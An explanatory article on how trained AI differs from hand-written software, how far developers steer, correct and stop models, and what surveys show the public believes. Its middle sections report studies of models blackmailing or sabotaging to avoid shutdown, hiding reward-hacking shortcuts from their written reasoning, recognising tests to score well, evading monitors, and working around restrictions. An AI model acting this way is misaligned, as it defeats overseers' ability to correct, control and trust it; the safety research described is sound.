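# What the public believes about how AI is made and whether it can be controlled

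## How a trained AI system differs from hand-written software

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do things people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face or answering a question in ordinary language. The best-known examples today are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, which its developer trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Most of what the model does comes from that training, and very little from instructions that a programmer wrote. Many people seem to believe the reverse. This may matter for politics, because someone who thinks engineers wrote an AI system's behaviour could easily assume that those engineers also understand and control it.

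Hand-written software follows instructions that people wrote and can read. In a payroll program, for example, one line sets the tax rate and another multiplies it by the salary. Large programs have bugs, and there may be no single engineer who knows the whole of one. Still, somebody wrote every line, and an engineer looking for a fault can follow the steps until they find the wrong one.

### One spam filter, built two ways

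A programmer who wants to keep junk out of an inbox can write a rule by hand that moves any message containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder. The program follows the rule exactly, so it also moves a genuine message from an aunt who has won a lottery prize. The programmer can then find the line responsible and add an exception for people in the address book. When spammers start spelling the word with a zero, the programmer has to add another line.

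The second way starts from a pile of old messages that people have already marked as spam or genuine. The programmer doesn't decide what "lottery" implies. Instead the word gets a weight, a number for how strongly its presence counts towards spam, and a training program finds the number. A standard formula turns the weight *w* into a probability that a message containing the word is spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), where e is about 2.718

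The weight starts at 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, a coin toss. Now the training program takes the first message with "lottery" in it. People had marked it as spam, so the correct label is 1, and the prediction was too low by 0.5. The program moves the weight by a small fraction of that miss. The fraction is the learning rate, here 0.1:

new weight = 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05

With a weight of 0.05, the filter would give the same message a probability of about 0.512. The change is deliberately tiny because one message is weak evidence. A second spam message raises the weight to about 0.099, and the aunt's genuine message, labeled 0, then lowers it to about 0.046. After thousands of messages, the weight hovers around the value where the increases and decreases cancel out. If nine in ten of the "lottery" messages were spam, that value is about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability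 of 0.9.

The programmer chose the messages, the formula, the learning rate and the words to count. The weight of 2.2 resulted from those choices, and nobody typed it in. If the same code were trained on the mail of a company that runs a lottery, where most such messages are genuine, the weight would be negative.

But anyone can still look at the weight in a filter this small, see what it means and overwrite it by hand. So a system's size, and not just training, does much to make it a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but don't understand its inner workings well.

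### From one weight to billions

Numbers like this weight are called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Reading one billion aloud, at one per second, would take about 32 years.

The first stage of training, pretraining, works on the same principle as the spam filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that the model takes a run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next in the text. It measures the error by cross-entropy, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.2 for the right token gives an error of 1.61, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The spam filter's update rule comes from the same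 measure, applied to two possible outcomes instead of many thousands. In each training step, the program slightly adjusts the parameters throughout the language model, each by a calculated amount, and the next step uses other text.

A trained model's parameters hold an approximation of how language continues in a given context, which Lin stresses is not a table of canned replies. This gives the model many abilities that nobody programmed. For example, nobody writes code for how to word a letter of condolence, but the training text contains such letters, and a model that predicts them well can also produce them.

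A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text but not especially good at helping people. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further to shape its behaviour, for example to make it helpful or to have it refuse some requests. Lin describes two common kinds of fine-tuning. In one, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training pushes it towards the sort they prefer. Both change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. One of the six misconceptions Lin lists is that fine-tuning is a removable safety filter on top of a neutral core.

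Once training ends, the model's parameters stay the same, even when people chat with it. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, the product around the model has stored notes and added them to the text the model receives.

### What developers choose

None of this leaves developers as bystanders. They decide a good deal:

- The training data, meaning which web pages, books, code and conversations go in and in what proportions.
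- The training goal, such as predicting the next token or earning a high score from human raters.
- What fine-tuning encourages and discourages.
- Written instructions in ordinary language. Many products put a block of these, the system prompt, ahead of every conversation.
- Filters around the model, which check what users type and what the model produces, and can block either.
- Access: who may use the model, with which tools, and whether outsiders can download its parameters.

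Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly groups the company's measures into model training, safeguards during use, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and a trusted-access programme.

Written instructions, such as a system prompt, come closest to what a layperson might mean by programming an AI. Unlike code, which a computer executes, a system prompt is more text for the model to continue from, and whether the model follows it depends on how training shaped its parameters. Developers also use written documents in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, and its content directly shapes those models. It also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as described, because training is difficult.

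DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose parameters anyone can download, is a clear example of how much these choices can do. Lin recounts that its developer fine-tuned it under constraints set by the state, so that it refuses some political questions or gives the official line. In the company's own app, separate filters also interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The developer largely got the behaviour it wanted, partly through the parameters and partly through the filters.

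### What they cannot read off or set directly

Developers can look at every parameter in a trained model, but no parameter is labelled "honesty" or "chemistry". They therefore can't look up what the model will do, or find a labelled setting to change when they want it to behave differently. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the research page of the company's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, says of models in its introduction that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

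Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay that because developers can't understand a model's internal mechanisms, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they never intended, and so struggle to rule it out. He adds that the same opacity makes it hard to prove that such dangers exist.

Researchers have since made some progress on the problem. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a mid-2026 research digest, describes tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, one such tool found signs that the model had registered it was being tested, though it hadn't written so. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a version that finds the intermediate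 steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. These tools show part of what a model is doing with a particular input, but they don't provide a list of everything it might do.

New ways to control a model directly are also at the research stage. A 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an attempt to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules of a model, which the developer could then switch on or off. This would give the developer direct control over one kind of content.

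For most purposes developers fall back on testing, but test results can mislead them. The interpretability talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, meaning that it never acted against its developer's intentions. The score was misleadingly good, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Training data can unintentionally have a similar effect. According to the mid-2026 digest, models trained on text about how developers monitor and test AI later evaded the monitors and scored as safer on benchmarks.

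### Steering beforehand

People who ask whether anyone controls AI may mean steering a system beforehand, correcting it afterwards, or stopping it. Developers can be good at one of these and poor at another. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the developers, which is a reason for some caution, although they do publish a fair number of their failures.

The most informative experiments on steering concern blackmail. Anthropic had found that AI models from several companies sometimes took flagrantly harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Before this training, the model took the harmful action 22% of the time across three kinds of test, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research,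 or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. In every example, the assistant declined to do the harmful thing. The rate of harmful behavior fell to 15%. That should surprise anyone used to ordinary software, where a rule against blackmail would need to be written only once. The researchers then generated new responses in which the assistant also talked through its ethics and values, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly three times as much data of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

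A much smaller set of examples did equally well, though it barely resembled the test. In these conversations the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The set used 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on near-copies hadn't improved results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the bad behaviour from the test but leaves most of the problem in place. They point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

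No one wrote the blackmail into the model. The researchers' best explanation is that safety training hadn't covered situations like the test, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that go wrong. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat, while the test had the model acting on its own with software tools. Two findings fit this explanation. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and less after training on invented stories about AIs that behave well.

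Google has described a case in which steering a model backfired. The developers were trying to discourage reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training task through a shortcut they didn't intend. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers as well. According to figures from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the written reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly level, so the penalty was probably the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026)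 gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers can shift a model's tendencies a long way, most dependably in situations like those they trained and tested for, but they can't guarantee how it will behave in others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and posts as evhub (2025), considered most models of that time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the blackmail results, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over to new situations and others don't, and they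 needed experiments to tell which were which.

### Correcting afterwards

When a trained model does something wrong, the developer has no faulty line of code to repair. They can instead change the system prompt, add a filter or train the model further.

More training works well on problems that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to ten such problems, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse). Each agent took one failure and searched the literature, then repeatedly proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the result against public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The gains carried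 over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) states that the fixes did not reduce general ability, but the paper states only that they largely preserved it.

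The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title limits its scope, because there is no benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed, and even a failure that has been noticed may have no known cause. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and have tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out. He sees a growing need for forensic work to establish why. Programmers usually find the cause of a fault in hand-written software before they fix it. Developers of a trained model may fix its behaviour without ever finding the cause, and then it is hard to know how widely the fix applies.

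Anyone who has a model's parameters can also correct the model. Lin describes how independent groups altered DeepSeek-R1, some by fine-tuning it on uncensored answers and others by removing the parameters most closely tied to censorship. The altered models answered the political questions and kept most of their other abilities. Safety training is stored in the parameters in the same way, so people with worse motives can try to remove it too.

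### Stopping

Stopping is the most mechanical of the three. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, or take a smaller step such as closing a user's account or removing a tool. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use. Some of them affected real websites, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Although those restrictions had failed, Anthropic could still cut the connection, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

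Two things weaken this kind of control. The first is releasing a model's parameters, as DeepSeek did, because the developer cannot then recall the copies.

Second, someone has to notice the trouble in time. People and monitoring programs now rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out, and Lindsey warns that this reasoning is becoming less reliable as a guide. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. More reassuringly, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior.

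The main evidence on whether a model might resist shutdown comes from fictional blackmail scenarios. In one set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The scenarios show what a model does when faced with shutdown, but they don't show that it could prevent a real one.

### What an accurate lay belief would be

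A person can have a roughly accurate understanding of this without knowing any mathematics. The companies that make AI systems strongly influence how the systems behave by choosing what they train on and what the training rewards. But the companies don't write the individual answers, often can't say why a system gave a particular one, and can't be sure how it will act in a situation nobody has tested. They can usually improve a behaviour once they have found and measured it, and they can switch off the copies they run themselves.

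If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the company that developed it probably never intended the advice and may not be able to explain it. But the company did choose the data, the fine-tuning, the tests and when to release the chatbot, so it is fair to ask what it did to prevent such answers and what it will do about future ones. People who believe that every behaviour was written in will wrongly conclude that an engineer put the advice there, on purpose or by mistake, and can quickly delete it. The opposite mistake is to believe that developers have no influence, which leads people to conclude that the AI made itself that way and that there is no point in blaming the company.

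People can mean different things when they say "AI is programmed". Engineers do write the code that runs the training, and the filters and the app around the model are also software, so the phrase is correct in that sense. The mistake is to believe that people wrote the system's behaviour as explicit rules or scripts. A survey question has to be worded carefully to tell these two beliefs apart.

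## Why people might assume AI is programmed, and why it might matter

The argument that this mistake has political consequences comes mostly from essays and online discussions. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, Ruthenis (2023), in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, made what amount to four claims:

1. Most people think programmers deliberately wrote everything an AI system can do.
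2. They therefore assume that somebody understands the system and can control it.
3. This assumption makes them worry less than they otherwise would.
4. If they learned the truth they would worry more, and campaigners could turn that worry into support for regulation.

The belief that AI is programmed has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is that a person implemented and understands each thing ChatGPT can do. The weaker form is that people can at least read the system, so engineers can make precise, predictable changes to it. Someone who hears that AI "learns from data" could give up the stronger belief and keep the weaker one, which is still quite reassuring.

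Ruthenis wrote "I don't have hard data" in the post and asked readers for some. When a commenter asked what the claim about the public was based on, Ruthenis cited comments in online communities that aren't about technology, conversations with people who don't follow AI, and memories of being tech-savvy but not especially interested in AI. Several commenters had had similar conversations. But people who work on AI risk meet an unusual selection of the public, and they probably remember astonished listeners better than indifferent ones. Pollsters have since asked people directly. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) interprets one set of results as showing that the public understands AI at a surface level but has fundamental misconceptions about how it works.

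Ruthenis was also less sure of the later steps. In the post, Ruthenis was "pretty sure" that the public doesn't know, expected "much more concern" if it did, and added only that this might be a good foundation for campaigns to regulate AI. Even if every step holds, the effect could be small. If 40% of adults think AI is programmed, and a perfect explanation persuades a tenth of them to start supporting regulation, overall support would rise by 4 percentage points (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04). These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to real ones, and people who already support regulation can't add to the increase.

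### "Grown, not crafted"

Similar statements reached a much larger audience in 2025. That April, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work. He thinks the alarm is justified and calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

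A character in a video game says a line of dialogue because a human programmed it to. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, says AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Their developers are like a gardener who picks the species, water, sunlight and trellis but can't predict the exact shape of the plant.

Amodei's remark about surprise gives Ruthenis some support, though it is another insider's impression. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) brought the point to general readers that June. It called this the "scariest, indisputable truth" about large language models and complained that Washington was doing nothing to slow or police the companies.

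Then in September Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". A commenter on Ruthenis's post had already been telling audiences, from students to politicians, that "we GROW AI". According to *Resources for Chapter 2*, the book's online companion, AI systems violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. Soares described training to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as tuning trillions of little knobs.

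According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers who grow an AI system rather than craft it can't reliably give it the goals they want, and that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would destroy humanity. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, agrees that chatbots remain fundamentally opaque but rejects the conclusion as unproven. He thinks nobody knows yet how hard it is to align a superhuman system with human interests, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, or what governments and companies will do before one exists.

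These writers also want different policies. Amodei asked for light rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, along with export controls on chips, and thought it was too early to make companies inspect the insides of their models. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that shuts down all research that could lead to superintelligence. "Support for regulation" in Ruthenis's fourth claim could mean support for either approach, and the explanation could make someone more supportive of disclosure rules without bringing them close to supporting a ban.

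People in the field also disagree about how to persuade the public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute thinks the public might rise up against AI if someone made the case without hedging, while others expect a moderate tone to work better. The review notes that each camp believes its sincere view is also better public relations. Ruthenis suggested the slogan "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes", and AI Impacts, a research group, has tested a similar argument on members of the public.

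### Do people have any picture of software?

Several people who replied to Ruthenis thought the post gave the public too much credit. One has a relative who edits photos for a living, and some of her customers don't know what a file is, even though they have emailed her files. This commenter wrote that for many people a computer is a magic box, and when it breaks "you go to a more powerful wizard to re-enchant it". A software developer added that ordinary software doesn't look predictable from the outside either. Companies constantly test variations on their users, so a program may behave differently from one day to the next, and it sometimes breaks for no visible reason.

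Ruthenis answered that people don't need a detailed picture. They know that AI is software and have a vague idea that people write software, so they assume that people write AI too. This seems plausible, but it changes the first claim, because people would then hold no belief about how AI works until something, perhaps a survey question, prompted them to think about it.

There is also some evidence that people without technical knowledge start from a different assumption. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Users with a background in computer science, and heavy users of language models, treated the strange answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the chatbot had acted of its own accord, and found it uncanny and frightening. By Ruthenis's reasoning, the novices should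 have been the ones to fall back on "just software". The result fits the third claim somewhat better, since the users who saw a machine making an error stayed calm, but their experience may explain this equally well.

As the remark about the wizard suggests, a customer who has never thought about programmers can still be reassured by assuming that some expert knows how AI works. An explanation of training wouldn't necessarily remove that reassurance. The customer would have to learn that even the experts don't fully understand AI.

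### Is "no idea" an exaggeration?

Other commenters objected to the post's title. One pointed out that nobody understands the weather, the immune system or a rocket's exhaust in the sense of being able to reduce them to a few labelled parts, yet people are comfortable flying. Engineers can't adjust the exhaust once the rocket has fired, but they can redesign the rocket. The commenter argued that developers similarly can't do much with a finished language model except train it, but that training changes it in "pretty predictable ways". One prediction was that every language model good at chess will turn out to have a lot of chess in its training data.

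Ruthenis replied that people who had thought of AI as ordinary software would hardly be reassured to hear that it is as chaotic as the weather.

The objection is right about the wording. Developers know a lot about how to give a model a skill they want. They know less about how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, as Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed. They also only partly understand what happens inside a model. Amodei reports that by April 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, and he guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken some of these concepts. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

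*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives a good example of how far this is from ordinary debugging. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that the parts of a small model most active on the question included some they had already linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

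The opposite exaggeration, that researchers now understand how AI works internally, has been more brazen. According to the same page, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate later admitted, when pressed, that it wasn't true.

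This affects what a truthful correction would contain, though it has little bearing on what the public believes. "Developers can steer these systems a long way but can't guarantee what they will do" is less alarming than "nobody has any idea how they work", and it might change opinion less.

### Drugs, crops and bridges

Another commenter distinguished engineered things whose behavior someone can easily explain, such as planes, bridges and the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), from those whose behavior no one can easily explain, such as crop varieties, most drugs and trained AI models. The commenter thought it would be at least a little misleading for campaigners to announce that nobody knows how crop varieties work, even though this is true in a sense.

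People in the thread replied that the public did object to genetically engineered crops, partly because nobody understood the details, and that some were reassured by the thought that farmers had been breeding plants for thousands of years. They also pointed out that a drug can't harm someone who doesn't take it, and that a new kind of wheat won't resist attempts to control it. Ruthenis argued that people should worry more about AI once they group it with drugs instead of bridges, and that they needn't be as relaxed about it as they are about drugs.

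The comparison shows that people can accept mechanisms they don't understand, but in the case of drugs, companies normally have to run trials before they can sell them. Someone who decides that AI is more like a drug than a bridge could calmly conclude that it needs similar testing. The explanation could therefore lead people to support regulation without frightening them. But governments regulate bridges too, and few people think building codes are unnecessary because engineers understand bridges so well. This is a difficulty for the whole argument, because believing that experts understand and control something doesn't have to reduce the demand for rules about it.

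### When the complaint is fair

One commenter defended the public in a reply, arguing that OpenAI deliberately gave ChatGPT its refusals and its bland, politically careful manner, and that these don't come from predicting internet text. In the commenter's view, people who complain that AI developers are programming bad behaviour into their products are therefore more right than wrong.

The complaint is fair when it concerns behaviour the developer intended, whether or not "programming" is the right word. DeepSeek's refusals on political subjects, for example, are there because the developer wanted them. The complaint is wrong only when people extend it to everything a model does, including behaviour no developer asked for, such as the blackmail.

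It also shows that the belief can have a different political effect from the one Ruthenis expected. Someone who thinks a company wrote every answer may well feel reassured, but if they dislike the answers, they can blame the company and may want the government to step in. If they then learn that the company's control is incomplete, they might suspect bias less but worry more about safety, and it is hard to guess which change would affect their view of regulation more. That probably depends a lot on how much they trusted the company to begin with.

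### An old belief that used to be true

For most of the history of computing, people were right to think that somebody had written a machine's behaviour. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her description still fit Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov a century and a half later. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. Lovelace's remark also holds for the code that trains a language model, but not for the parameters that training produces.

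A person who learned about computers from a spreadsheet or a chess program learned, correctly, that programmers write the rules such software follows. ChatGPT appeared on the same screen as their other software, so they had no obvious reason to think it was made differently.

But the public has never had only this picture. In a 1963 US survey, published in 1970, Robert Lee found that people saw computers both as useful tools and as awe-inspiring "thinking machines". The two views were largely independent, so the same person could hold both.

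People who know some programming can make a slightly different mistake. One commenter on Ruthenis's post has friends with coding experience who say that ChatGPT doesn't really write anything and just copies from a database or the internet. The same commenter often sees people describe image generators as programs that take pictures from the internet and merge them. In this view, programmers wrote the procedure that finds and combines existing material, but not the output itself. A survey whose only options are "programmed" and "trained" may misclassify people who hold this view.

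Everyday language probably helps sustain the belief that AI is programmed. Ruthenis treats the phrase "programmed to" as a sign of what people think, and a commenter had seen it in many news articles, such as in statements that ChatGPT is "programmed to avoid violence". The phrase is weak evidence of what people think, because they also say that humans are programmed to like sugar without meaning that anyone wrote code. The commenter suspected that many non-technical people use the word loosely enough to include training. Still, a reader who sees the phrase every week but never sees an explanation of training could easily come to take it literally.

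### Feeling that one understands

People can hold a wrong picture of AI for a long time if they never notice the gaps in it. Psychologists have studied this problem with much simpler devices. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original experiments, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. After learning to use a 7-point scale, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

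The ratings fell after people tried to explain. In two of the studies, they fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.49), usually considered a medium-sized effect. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, told Cook that people had started, on average, around the middle of the scale. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

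One possible reason is that people answer an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Similarly, a person who uses a chatbot every day may mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works. The experiments suggest why someone who thinks AI is programmed might feel no need to check, but they don't show that this mistake leads people to think so.

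People also gain confidence from experts' understanding, which is closer to the reassurance Ruthenis had in mind. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) invented natural phenomena, including a glowing rock and a weather system that rains helium, and described them without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not, then asked everyone to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7.

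Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports that people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it. In the first experiment, with 69 people, the average rating was 2.42 for those who heard this and 1.79 for the rest, though neither group learned how the phenomenon worked. In the second, with 106 people, the averages were 1.93 and 1.63. Sloman and Rabb also added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the government kept the explanation secret. The average there was 1.77, and they concluded that the effect disappears when people can't access the experts' knowledge.

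The third experiment, with 244 people, tested two other possible explanations: that participants felt social pressure to claim understanding, or that they were rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand. Sloman and Rabb described some phenomena as simple and others as complex, but this made no difference to the effect. In the fourth, 257 people read even shorter descriptions and a reminder that a description is not an explanation. The gap remained, at 2.10 against 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found the effect in China, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

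These differences are small, and the ratings are near the bottom of the scale. Participants also rated only their own understanding, not whether the thing was safe, whether anyone controlled it or whether the government should regulate it. The general habit of treating other people's knowledge as partly one's own is what carries over to AI. *Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) argues that scientists rely on other minds in much the same way, and that this is part of how science works. Relying on experts is normally sensible, but it misleads people about AI because experts understand AI much less well than they understand a zipper or a bridge.

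The result on secrecy is relevant to AI because companies keep many details of their models to themselves. If the effect holds for AI, people who know about the secrecy should feel less of this borrowed understanding. We can't tell from Sloman and Rabb's experiments whether they would also feel less safe.

### What people compare AI to

If most people thought of AI as hand-written software, one might expect them to compare it to software. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month online, matched to the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like...". A clustering program sorted the answers by meaning, and the researchers then merged the clusters by hand into 20 broader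 metaphors.

The table groups some of those metaphors by where they suggest an AI system's behaviour comes from. Cheng and colleagues didn't code the answers this way, so the groups are only a rough guide.

| What AI resembles | Metaphors | Combined share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A device or program | Tool, computer | About 18% |
| A mind or a robot | Brain, robot | About 18% |
| A store of knowledge to look things up in | Search engine, library | About 14% |
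| A person who helps | Assistant, teacher, friend | About 13% |
| Something that learns or grows | Child, animal, lifeform | About 7% |
| Something supernatural | Genie, god, folklore character | About 6% |

No single picture of AI dominates the answers. Devices, programs and stores of knowledge together make up about a third of them, and not all of those imply that someone wrote the AI's behaviour. One participant compared AI to a car engine, where the more you put in, the more you get out. The idea that AI looks things up is common, as Ruthenis's commenters had noticed. A few people came quite close to describing how training works, including one who compared it to teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it for getting them right.

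The researchers told participants that the task was "not about accuracy", so a metaphor is not a statement of belief. Someone who writes that AI is like a friend may know that it is software. But the answers make it less likely that people can only picture AI as ordinary software.

During the study, people compared AI less often to a computer or a search engine and more often to a teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot or god. The share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34%. Some of this change may come from the people who write about AI. Lin cites research which found that computer scientists increasingly use humanlike language in their papers, and that news coverage amplifies it. If the trend has continued since August 2024, fewer people may now believe that AI is ordinary software, and more may believe that it is something like a person. That belief is also inaccurate,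 and it affects how much people trust AI.

Cheng and colleagues also measured trust in AI, but not support for regulation. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the answer explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and how humanlike, warm and competent each one made AI seem, raised this to 21%. The metaphors that most strongly predicted trust were god, brain and thief, with thief predicting lower trust. Tool and computer were not among them, although one would have expected them to be if people stayed calm about AI mainly because they saw it as ordinary software. Trust isn't the same as an absence of worry, however.

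## What surveys find about how people think AI is made

The metaphors Americans choose for AI suggest that few see it only as ordinary software, but they don't show how people think AI came to behave as it does. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults more directly, and weighted the answers to match the national population. Their report focused on attitudes towards AI, but they also released the full data, which Mishra used to work out how people answered four questions about what chatbots do and how they work.

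On the first question, 86% of people knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. The rest thought that chatbots mainly play video games (5%), control robots (5%) or manage spreadsheets (4%). People did much worse on two questions about how AI works.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text (correct) | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
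| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it something? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

The shares for the first of these questions add up to 95%, so a fourth option presumably took the rest.

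A third of American adults chose the answer that Ruthenis thought most people would give. Another 23% think people typed in the answers, so 56% believe that people wrote the AI's behaviour in some way. But on the second question only 21% chose the script, or 27% including those who thought a human was replying. The share of Americans who believe AI is programmed ranges from about a fifth to just over half, depending on the question and which answers one includes.

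The margin of error is ±3.2 percentage points. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of about 2 points, but weighting makes some people's answers count more than others', which reduces the survey's precision to about that of an unweighted survey of 940 people. The 33% could therefore easily be 30% or 36%, and the right answer's 6-point lead over the programmers' rules is only just larger than chance could produce. The database's 17-point lead over next-word guessing is too large to be explained by chance.

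College graduates and frequent users of AI did better than other people on the question about how AI learns to write. Members of Gen Z did best, and older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules. This fits the idea that people apply what they learned from older software to AI. But older people also use chatbots less, according to a Pew Research Center survey that ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes. That could also explain the pattern, and Mishra doesn't give the percentages that would help separate the two explanations.

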